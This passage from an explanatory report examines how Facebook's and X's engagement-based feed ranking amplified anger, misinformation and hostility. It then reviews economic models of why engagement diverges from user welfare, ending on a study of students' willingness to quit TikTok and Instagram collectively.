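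The metric also helped Facebook's business for only a short time. By April 2018 it was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September Facebook had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video, although Zuckerberg had said people should watch less video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions.

### The angry face

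Facebook added five reaction emojis in 2016 and decided the following year to count each one as five likes. Staff reasoned that choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than tapping "like" and so shows a stronger response. One employee warned beforehand that this could favour controversial posts.

An angry face is also an ambiguous signal. Zuckerberg once suggested publicly that people could use it to show they disliked something, but doing so would have prompted the system to show them more posts like it.

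Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and false health claims than on other posts. Staff proposed giving the emojis different weights, but managers dropped the plan at the last minute. One employee later said "the voice of caution" had won because the company didn't want to rank emotions against each other. Some colleagues had argued that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. This is a real objection, but Facebook was also making a judgment about anger when it counted an angry reaction as five likes.

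Merrill and Oremus trace the cuts that followed:

| When | Weight of "angry" (a like = 1) | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | "love" raised to 2 |

By 2020 Facebook also had research showing that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Public relations played some part in the choice of the final weight. Metz quotes a July 2020 proposal in which staff say they asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

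When the weight reached zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. Merrill and Oremus don't give the size of these effects. Facebook also changed other weights that September and stopped counting one-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed. Those changes may explain some of the improvement.

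Some critics thought the press had made too much of the angry face. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that Facebook had given all the new emojis the same weight, and Reason (2021) noted that people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. At five points each, that makes 55 billion points for love and about 2 billion for anger. The critics are right that Facebook hadn't singled out anger for promotion, but angry reactions could be rare across the whole site and still lift the posts where they were concentrated. For example, a rumour with 100 angry faces gets 500 points, while a birthday photo with 300 likes and 30 hearts gets 450.

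### Reshares of reshares

Another part of the score, which staff called "downstream MSI", gave a post more points if the system predicted that people other than the reader would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares.

Suppose a woman's cousin shares a rumour about a vaccine. She has only a 1% chance of resharing it, but if she does, the system predicts 300 points' worth of comments and shares from the people who see it after her. With these invented numbers, the downstream part adds 3 points to the rumour's score in her feed, the same as a 10% chance that she will write a long comment. She may have no interest in the rumour, but it ranks high for her partly because of how other people would respond if she reshared it.

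Internal researchers had found misinformation, toxicity and violent content to be "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. In later tests, reducing the downstream component for political and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

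The restriction to two subjects was a weakness, because software had to recognise which posts were political. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, Facebook's internal plan for a month-long test in countries at risk of violence, notes that the political classifier missed many posts in such countries. Staff proposed removing the downstream share prediction for all content there, and comparing this with slowing down posts that were spreading quickly through reshares and with demoting posts two or more reshares from the original. None of these measures required judging what a post said. Staff reported that demoting these later reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

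In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, took Zuckerberg a proposal from Facebook's integrity team to extend the downstream change. According to her notes, he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". That condition was hard to meet because the downstream component existed to produce more comments and shares, which MSI counted, so removing it would probably lower MSI even if users were better off. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told the Wall Street Journal that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and limit the damage.

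### Posts that were "bad for the world"

Facebook could also demote a harmful post by cutting its score, without changing the weights. This worked less well than staff had assumed because scores had no upper limit, as a data scientist discovered in 2019. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion, and cutting such a score in half still left the post at the top of the feed.

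Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, describe how Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. In 2020 a team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts.

The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team wrote in its summary that the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and that this had prompted a different approach. The second version, which Facebook shipped, demoted more posts but less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, and neither sessions nor time spent fell.

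Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the employees who spoke to the Times had no authority over such decisions. But the drop was in sessions, and the team gave that drop in its own summary as the reason for trying again.

The fall in visits might mean that people missed something they valued, but it might equally mean that provocative posts bring people back whether or not they are glad of it afterwards. "Bad for the world" also doesn't mean "I don't want to see this", since a person can enjoy celebrity gossip and think the world would be better without it. The test shows that Facebook could act on a judgment its users had expressed, and that it chose the weaker version because the stronger one reduced visits.

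### What Facebook changed later

Some of the strongest measures were temporary. A few days after the US election of November 2020, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a secret score for the quality of each news publisher. The change made posts from CNN and NPR more visible and posts from highly partisan pages on both sides less visible. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, and Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said that Facebook had never planned to keep it. The company did permanently stop recommending political groups. After the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, it also capped the weight on live video at 60 times the normal value. The weight had previously gone as high as 600 times.

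In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The tests came close to what Stepanov's team had asked for 16 months earlier, though only for politics. Facebook later made news and politics less prominent in general, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes the worry that people who see less news also know less and are easier to mislead.

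The angry reaction still had a weight of zero in October 2021, according to a company spokesperson. The leaked documents don't extend past 2021, so they can't show whether a long comment still counts as much as thirty likes.

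## Twitter and X: what the algorithm promotes and what users say they want

Most of the evidence about Facebook's ranking came from inside the company. Twitter, which became X in July 2023, is easier to study from outside because users can switch between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and a chronological one. Researchers can use a browser extension to collect both feeds for the same person and compare them with what that person says they want. Two teams did this in 2023 and 2024, one asking people about individual tweets and the other about their values in general.

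### Two feeds for the same person

Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). Each participant installed an extension that hid the page while it copied the first ten tweets from her engagement-ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts she followed. She then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet. People could take part up to four times, and 1,730 sets of answers passed the attention checks.

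Participants rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad each tweet's author seemed, and how much the tweet made them feel each emotion. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent.

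Earlier studies found that emotional tweets get more engagement, but that could reflect whom people choose to follow. Someone who follows angry columnists will see angry tweets in either feed. Comparing two feeds for the same person largely removes this problem, but not entirely, because the algorithm also influences whom people follow over time.

The engagement-ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, measured against how much participants' chronological feeds differed from one another. On a five-point scale where zero means "not at all", average anger was 0.35 in the chronological feed and 0.55 in the engagement-ranked one, so most tweets in both feeds weren't angry. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. The engagement-ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24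 standard deviations. After reading them, participants felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

Milli and colleagues expected readers to feel happier and less angry with the engagement-ranked tweets, because platforms test whether their algorithms bring people back. Readers felt a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. A feed can apparently be more upsetting and more enjoyable at once, which may be part of why people return to it.

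When asked what they wanted to see, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection across all tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the chronological selection for political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. If yes counts as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1, the algorithm's political tweets averaged 0.47 and the chronological ones 0.52, so people still wanted far more of the algorithm's political tweets than they rejected. Twitter's own experiments had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, but the extra time came with almost no improvement in how much they said they wanted the tweets.

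The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and 77% leaned left. They also judged every tweet, while people normally scroll past many without much thought. The study measured feelings just after reading a tweet and did not test whether a feed changes political attitudes over several weeks. An experiment on X later in 2023 examined that question (see the section on switching off personalised ranking).

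### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the same answers to build a third feed. They ranked the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, putting those the person wanted first, then those they were indifferent to, then those they didn't want. They broke ties at random and kept the top ten. They also tried a version that penalised hostile tweets, shown in the last column below. The averages come from the preprint, which has the same title (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

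| Average per tweet | Chronological | Ranked by engagement | Ranked by stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 = not at all) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Share hostile to the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Partisanship (0 to 2) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Reader's happiness (0 = not at all) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
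| Reader wants tweets like it (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The last row had to improve, because the researchers used those same answers to choose the tweets. The other rows are more informative. Ranking by stated preference made the feed less angry, less hostile and less partisan than engagement ranking did, and readers had found its tweets more pleasant.

Some of that improvement would have happened without asking people what they wanted, because half of the tweets in the pool came from the calmer chronological feed. Ten tweets picked at random from the pool would have scored about halfway between the first two columns, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall in anger, hostility and partisanship. Selecting by stated preference did reduce all three further, but by less than a direct comparison with the engagement-ranked feed suggests.

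As a side effect, the stated-preference feed showed readers fewer tweets from their political opponents, which accounted for almost all of its drop in partisanship. Of the three feeds, it had the highest share of tweets from the reader's own side and the lowest share from the other side. Similarly, hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side barely changed, making up 34% of political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and 33% in the stated-preference feed. For example, a Democrat who says she wants to see insults about Republicans but not about Democrats will see less hostility overall, but about as many attacks on Republicans.

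Asking people what they want may not correct the biases in their clicks. Agan and colleagues found that ranking by engagement on Facebook favoured people's own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preference reduced this effect. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for politics. They suggest that people may favour their own political side partly by deliberate choice, in which case asking them to reflect won't necessarily remove the bias.

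The ranking could only choose from about twenty tweets, though, and few of those may have been polite ones from the other side. Someone who rejects the opposing tweets in this pool might accept better ones. The stated-preference tweets also didn't make readers feel significantly better or worse about either political side than the engagement-ranked tweets did.

### A half-point penalty

To reduce the one-sidedness, the researchers subtracted half a point from any tweet that was hostile to its author's political opponents. A hostile tweet the reader wanted then scored 0.5, below a civil tweet she wanted (1) but above a civil one she was indifferent to (0), so the penalty only broke ties between tweets she had rated equally.

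This cut the share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents from 33% to 17%. The feed satisfied readers' stated preferences just as well, and according to Milli and colleagues it no longer increased their exposure to their own side.

The penalty could have such a large effect because many tweets tied. People said yes to at least half of the tweets on average, so there were often enough wanted tweets to fill most of the feed, and a hostile one could be left out with little loss to the reader. This should be even easier on a real platform, which has many more tweets to choose from. But the platform would have to predict most people's answers instead of asking for them, and predictions rarely tie. If the system gives a hostile tweet a score of 0.8 and a civil one 0.6, a half-point penalty moves the civil tweet ahead even though the reader would probably prefer the hostile one. The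 platform would then have to decide how far to go against readers' preferences to reduce hostility.

The researchers did not preregister either alternative ranking. Nobody used either as a live feed, so the results can't show whether people would visit as often or how authors would change their tweets in response.

### Comparing the feed with people's values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with users' general values rather than their opinions of single posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and collected each person's Following and For You feeds. They measured participants' values with a survey scale developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

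Schwartz's scale has 19 basic values, which fall into four groups. Self-transcendence covers concern for others, with values such as caring, dependability and protecting nature. Conservation covers order and continuity, including tradition, societal security and obeying rules. The other two groups are more individualistic. Openness to change covers independence and new experience, and self-enhancement covers success and power. A language model, trained on human judgments, labelled the values each post expressed.

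The researchers then estimated how each value affected whether X promoted a post from an account the participant followed. X favoured posts expressing conservation values most (coefficient 0.133) and slightly favoured those expressing openness to change (0.034). It demoted posts expressing self-enhancement (−0.036) and self-transcendence (−0.054). Among individual values, it favoured rule conformity most and, of those the paper lists, demoted caring most.

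Epstein and colleagues used rank correlation to compare two rankings of the 19 values, one by their importance to a person and one by how strongly the algorithm amplifies them. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The correlation between a person's values and the posts from accounts they followed averaged 0.302, with no difference between Democrats and Republicans. But the correlation between people's values and what the algorithm amplified was −0.150 overall, −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans.

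Participants noticed the party difference but underestimated the problem. The values they thought the algorithm amplified had a correlation with their own values of 0.162 among Republicans and 0.031 among Democrats.

A preregistered replication found a similar result for Democrats (−0.199) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.037). These results suggest that X's ranking worked against Democrats' stated values and made little difference for Republicans. Most participants in the 2023 study leaned left, so their low opinion of the algorithm's political tweets may partly reflect that the ranking works worse for Democrats.

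A correlation of −0.150 is weak. It describes the direction in which ranking shifts a feed, so a feed that matched a person's values fairly well before ranking could shift away from them and still match overall. The analysis also covers only posts from followed accounts, while For You includes posts from strangers. Epstein and colleagues seem to have estimated one set of amplification coefficients for all participants. If so, the party gap shows that X's general amplification of conservation values suits Republicans better, but doesn't show that the algorithm learned something different about each Democrat.

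People can also want to see posts that don't match their values. For example, someone who cares little for tradition may be happy to see a friend's photos of a church wedding. The survey answers themselves may be skewed, since people may rate caring highly partly because it sounds good. The study also didn't measure anger, though people often describe it as a study of ragebait, meaning posts designed to make people angry.

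It is also not obvious that a feed should match its reader's values as closely as possible. The team has built a browser extension, described in a later section, that re-ranks posts by values the user chooses. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein warned of "value echo chambers", where people see only posts that agree with them. He guessed that many people also want to see diverse posts, but said he had no data on this. The stated-preference feed from 2023 gives some reason to doubt his guess, at least for politics.

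### Do people reply to what they dislike?

Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did on X in the 24 hours after installing the extension. The table shows how well the values in the posts they engaged with matched their own. This may help explain why an algorithm trained on people's behaviour would promote other values, even if people follow accounts that share theirs.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
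|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values quite well, but replies didn't. This makes sense, because people repost things they want to be associated with, while many replies are arguments. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's account of the study, overstates the finding when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which wasn't true of likes or reposts for either party.

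Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement, but Epstein and colleagues suggest that they had a large influence because X weights them heavily. For example, a Democrat argues with a conservative post, the algorithm counts the reply as a sign of interest and shows her more such posts, and she replies again.

The reply figures are based on little data. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, so 6.8% is about 65 replies for both parties together. A handful of unusually argumentative people could change the result. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test with much more data.

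Another explanation doesn't depend on the user replying to anything. The algorithm learns from everybody's behaviour, and the posts that got the most engagement across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. It may therefore promote such posts to a Democrat because they are popular with other people. Both explanations could be true.

### What X's code can show

The reply explanation holds only if X predicts replies, adds those predictions to the ranking score, and gives them enough weight to affect the ranking. The scoring formula described earlier meets the first two conditions, and it doesn't distinguish friendly replies from furious ones.

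The weight of a reply is harder to establish. When Twitter released its code in March 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Twitter soon updated the file. The version most people now cite, listed in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), gives a reply 13.5 points, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5, which is where the figure of 27 likes per reply comes from.

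Under those weights, replies would supply between half and two-thirds of the points from the engagement in the 2024 study, despite making up only 6.8% of the actions. For every 100 actions, the replies would be worth about 92 points. The other 93 actions would be worth 47 points if they were all likes and 93 if they were all reposts.

The 2023 formula also rewarded quarrels by giving 75 points to a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with, so an argument in which both sides took part could score far more than an insult nobody answered. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. A 1% chance that the user would give negative feedback therefore cancelled out a 5.5% chance that she would reply. These penalties help only if people who argue with a post also press the button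 to see fewer like it, and the YouTube studies suggest that many people never use such buttons.

These weights were about 18 months old when Epstein and colleagues collected their data. Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter kept the weights apart from the code because it changed them often. So the published material shows that the feedback loop was possible and, with the 2023 weights, likely to be strong, but not how strong it was in autumn 2024 or how much of the mismatch it caused. To find that out, X would have to change the reply weight for a random group of users and see how their feeds changed.

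### X says it has changed the reply predictor

The best evidence for the feedback loop came from Nikita Bier, whom 404 Media describes as X's former head of product. He responded to coverage of the study in a post on X on 18 August 2026, the day after it appeared, saying that the claim about replies had been true but no longer was. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait in people's feeds, and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it.

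Bier said that in July X had started multiplying the reply prediction by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He was probably referring to a change he announced on 13 July, which Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) describes. At the time he called it a small tweak to make posts more visible to mutuals (people who follow each other), because the algorithm had been missing that data.

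Suppose a user has a 1% chance of replying to a friend's holiday photo and a 6% chance of replying to a stranger's provocation. Before the change, replies added six times as much to the provocation's score as to the photo's. Now they add two and a half times as much to the photo's score as to the provocation's. X hasn't lowered the provocation's own score, so a user whose friends rarely post may notice little difference, and friends can post ragebait too.

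Facebook tried something similar in 2018, when it counted interactions between strangers at 0.3 of their full value. Political parties still reported that attacks did best. X's factor of 15 is much larger, so its change could work better, but Bier gave no data and didn't say how X defined or counted ragebait. In Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, the reporter said his own feed suggested otherwise, but that is only one person's impression. Nobody outside X has yet repeated either audit on the new system.

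X seems to have gone further since then. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from late 2026, Peter Mick, a user who follows the code releases, reports that a reply between mutuals is now worth 20 points and a like 0.708. A reply between mutuals would therefore count as about 28 likes, almost the same ratio as in 2023. If the 20 points already include the fifteenfold boost, a reply to a stranger would be worth fewer than two likes, a very large reduction. Mick also found labels for posts that push people to reply. According to X's description of the labels, such posts get no credit for predicted replies, but Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was active because one of the switches that controls it isn't in the public code.

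## Four models of why engagement and user welfare come apart

YouTube, Facebook and X each responded to problems with clicks, comments and replies by changing the signal or its weight. A better signal may not be enough, because in the models below engagement and user welfare diverge even when the platform measures engagement perfectly. In the first model, they diverge even when the platform also aims only to make its users better off. Each model isolates one cause and mostly assumes the others are absent. The models also define welfare differently, which matters when they imply conflicting fixes.

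### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that cares only about the user's welfare but can observe only how long she stays. The platform is like a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest wants more or hopes someone will move the bowl out of reach.

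The user in this model has two selves. The impulsive one ("system 1") reacts to whatever is on the screen, and the reflective one ("system 2") thinks ahead. Only the reflective self's gains and losses count as welfare. Four quantities determine how a session goes:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she still wants more.
- W is what the time spent on one item would have been worth elsewhere.
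- q, the "span" of the content, is the chance after each item that the reflective self wants another. On average she wants 1/(1 − q) items.
- p, the "moreishness" of the content, is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything.

Until the reflective self has had enough, each item gains her v̄ − W. After that, items are worth nothing to her and still cost W each, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. If T is the number of items in a session and S is the user's welfare, then

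E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second formula gives a negative number, the reflective self never opens the app, and both engagement and welfare are zero.

Two invented feeds show how far the formulas can diverge.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Items she wants, 1/(1 − q) | 2 | 2 |
| Value of each wanted item, v̄ | 2 | 4 |
| Items she watches after having had enough, p/(1 − p) | 0 | 8 |
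| Session length | 2 | 10 |
| Average value per item watched | 2 | 0.8 |
| Cost of time per item, W | 1 | 1 |
| Total welfare | +2 | −2 |

Feed B gets five times the engagement of Feed A and leaves the user worse off than if she had stayed away. Its good items are twice as good as Feed A's, but it also shows her eight items she didn't want.

The forward-looking user in the model would foresee the loss and avoid Feed B. She gets the −2 only if she underestimates how long she will stay or arrives without having decided to. Kleinberg and colleagues mention the second possibility. A friend's link or an embedded video can put someone in the feed before the reflective self can refuse.

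The same foresight explains why heavy users sometimes quit all at once. In the next table, only Feed B's moreishness changes.

| Moreishness, p | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.857 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.889 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

A platform that tunes this feed by experiment sees sessions grow from two items to eight and then stop altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, engagement is highest at the setting where the user gains nothing. Real users have different alternatives to the app, so they would quit at different points, and the platform would see longer sessions among fewer people.

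More engagement can also mean more welfare. If Feed A shows more material that the user really wants, so that q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, she watches five items instead of two and her welfare rises from 2 to 5. The platform can't tell from session length alone which kind of change it has made. Often it will have made both, because content that is hard to put down may also be better. If each 0.1 of moreishness added to Feed A also adds 0.2 to the value of its wanted items, welfare rises from 2 to 3 as sessions grow from two items to three, then falls, reaching zero at about seven items.

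Engagement and welfare can diverge even when users aren't impulsive. A platform can gain engagement by replacing one short, useful video with a long series that explains the same thing, as with the man and his dripping tap. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the feed with the most engagement differs from the feed with the most welfare, the first is either more moreish or has a longer span and less value per item. Engagement is a good guide to welfare if nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

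They offer no data on how moreish any real feed is. They also assume that the user accurately predicts what a visit will be worth, and that using the app doesn't change her habits. It is harder to say whether only the reflective self's preferences should count. If the impulsive self's enjoyment also counted, some of the eight unwanted items in Feed B might be worth having.

### Why recommending worthy things can backfire

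*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) explains why recommending better things can fail to help people who watch too much junk. One of the three once ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

In their model, each item has an "enrichment" u, which is its real value to the user, and a "temptation" v, which is its immediate pull. The user picks whichever option has the highest value of λu + (1 − λ)v, where a low λ means that temptation dominates. One of the options is always something outside the platform. Here are some invented numbers, with λ at 0.25:

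| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 8 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Cat video | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Online gambling (outside the platform) | 0 | 6 | 4.50 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user gambles instead and gets an enrichment of 0. If it recommends the science show, she watches it and gets 5. If it also recommends the cat video, she picks that and gets 1. In standard models, an extra suggestion is harmless because the user can ignore it, but here it can lower her enrichment.

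Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment, taking into account what the user would otherwise be doing. For a student who should be revising, her notes may be more valuable than any video. The best recommendation is then a worthwhile but slightly dull video, after which she returns to her notes, though a platform paid by advertisers has little reason to recommend it.

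The policy outperformed the alternatives in simulations with 1,000 artificial users and in a test using film ratings from the MovieLens website. But MovieLens doesn't record which recommended films people passed over, so Anwar and colleagues simulated those choices and treated their estimated temptation values as true. The test therefore shows only that the policy works if the model is right. They also say the policy suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where people have consumed a post almost as soon as they see it.

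Another option for a system that recommends outings is to suggest nothing, or something safer, when the traveller would probably regret the trip. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) tested this approach. It beat ordinary recommendations in nearly all of the variations, though the travellers were again simulated.

### Enjoyment that choices don't reveal

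The model in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) leaves out temptation. Users always choose the option they value most, and their welfare is the value of that option. The platform sees each choice but not how much the user enjoyed it.

The platform can show two items on each visit. Popular items are worth 1 to every user. Niche items are worth a lot to a few fans and −1 to everyone else, and their average value across users is 0. For example, if 5% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 19 to each of them. Choosing neither item is worth 0. All these values vary a little at random, so a user sometimes passes over an item she would normally like.

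When the screen shows two popular items, a user picks one of them 84% of the time. If the platform replaces one with a niche item, the chance that a user picks either item falls to 76% for ordinary users and rises to almost 100% for fans. This lowers total engagement, because there are nineteen ordinary users for every fan. But the average value a fan gets from a visit rises from about 2 to about 19. Engagement can't reflect that gain, because each choice counts once, however much the user values the item.

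Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans of niche items are rare enough, the policy that maximizes engagement never shows those items, so it never identifies the fans.

They propose that the platform start by showing one item of each kind. If the user picks the niche item, the platform keeps offering that kind. Once her choices make her less likely to be a fan than she seemed at the start, it goes back to showing two popular items. The test has little downside because the popular item is still available and the test is usually short. An ordinary user picks the niche item only 9% of the time, so one visit is usually enough to rule her out as a fan.

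The table compares this policy with showing only popular items. The discount factor is the weight the platform gives each visit relative to the one before, so a factor of 0 means only the current visit counts.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in user welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

Besbes and colleagues calculated these averages for the limiting case in which fans are extremely rare and each gains an enormous amount, while nearly everyone else is very slightly worse off. The conflict between engagement and welfare also depends on fans being rare. With a discount factor of 0.99, the model's formulas imply that the test raises engagement too once fans make up more than about 0.6% of users. A patient platform would then explore out of self-interest, so the problem may be impatience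 in many realistic cases.

In further simulations, Besbes and colleagues dropped the assumption that the platform knows how much users value each kind of item. After a fixed trial period, the platform showed each user whichever kind they had chosen more often. This still gave large welfare gains for a tiny loss of engagement, provided that the high values were concentrated among few people. But the model has only one niche. With hundreds, even one trial visit for each would take up half the screen for a long time. The model also leaves out boredom and, as Besbes and colleagues acknowledge, users with inconsistent preferences.

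### Creators who respond to the ranking

So far the content has stayed the same whatever the platform does. In reality creators adapt, as the makers of misleading thumbnails did on YouTube. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, treat this as a game. Each creator makes one post and chooses how much quality to put into it and how many "gaming tricks", such as clickbait or insults. In their simplest example,

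user's utility = quality − tricks/t + α

engagement = quality + tricks

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the value of a post that took no effort, and γ is below 1, so tricks take less effort than quality. Being recommended is worth 1 to a creator. The platform shows each user the most engaging post among those at least as good for her as leaving.

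When all users are alike and α is positive, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendation. For example, suppose tricks take no effort and α and t are both 1. A post with no tricks and no added quality has a utility of 1 and no engagement. A rival who adds half a unit of clickbait gets all the recommendations, and users keep watching because their utility is still 0.5. Another creator then adds 0.6. Creators keep adding clickbait until utility reaches zero, beyond which users would leave. To get more engagement after that, a creator has to add just enough quality along with the tricks to keep users from leaving, so users gain nothing from the continued competition.

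Under random recommendation, effort doesn't improve creators' chances of being shown, so they make none. Users get plain posts with a utility of 1. The platform still screens out posts that are worse for users than leaving, which makes the policy more reasonable than it sounds. The utility of 1 depends on effortless posts having some value, because users get nothing under either system if α is zero or negative.

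Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two types of user, one more tolerant of tricks than the other. Engagement ranking is better for users in some of these cases and worse in others. The cases where it is better require the two types to be fairly similar. This is probably because a post that the less tolerant users barely accept is better than leaving for the more tolerant users, who therefore keep a benefit that competition would otherwise remove. If the types are very different, creators can target each one separately.

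The model also predicts that quality and tricks will rise together, because users will put up with more tricks only if the quality is higher. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on tweets that Milli and colleagues had collected, measuring tricks by the author's anger and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.131 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.086 in the chronological one. Likes are a form of engagement, so the result may only show that angry tweets attract more likes.

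When users are alike, making tricks harder lowers the average quality of what they consume, because creators have to spend more of their effort on tricks to keep up. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as Twitter did, since creators would no longer waste effort working them out. But the two-creator example above suggests that this could also leave users slightly worse off. Users gain nothing on average when tricks take no effort, but they gain about 0.08 when a unit of tricks takes half as much effort as a unit of quality, because some creators stop before utility reaches zero. Both figures are far below the 1 that users would get from random recommendation.

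Immorlica and colleagues assume that creators care only about having their content shown. Their model leaves out creators who depend on subscribers or a reputation, and so have a reason to give users something of value.

### Users who stay because everyone else does

A student may keep TikTok on her phone mainly because all her friends use it. She could have perfect self-control and a feed that suits her, and still wish the app didn't exist.

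Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with more than 1,000 US college students, asking about TikTok in July 2023 and Instagram in August and September. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much she would need if the researchers were also paying all the other participants at her university to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether she would like all the participants, including herself, to deactivate, and how much she would pay or need to be paid for that to happen.

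The students' answers could have real consequences. The researchers used a standard procedure that sets the offer at random, so a student gains nothing by exaggerating. They also told students, truthfully, that they would carry out the mass deactivation at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students.

| Average answer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, to leave alone | need $59 | need $47 |
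| Users, to leave when the others are leaving too | need $40 | need $36 |
| Users, for everyone to leave | would pay $28 | would pay $10 |
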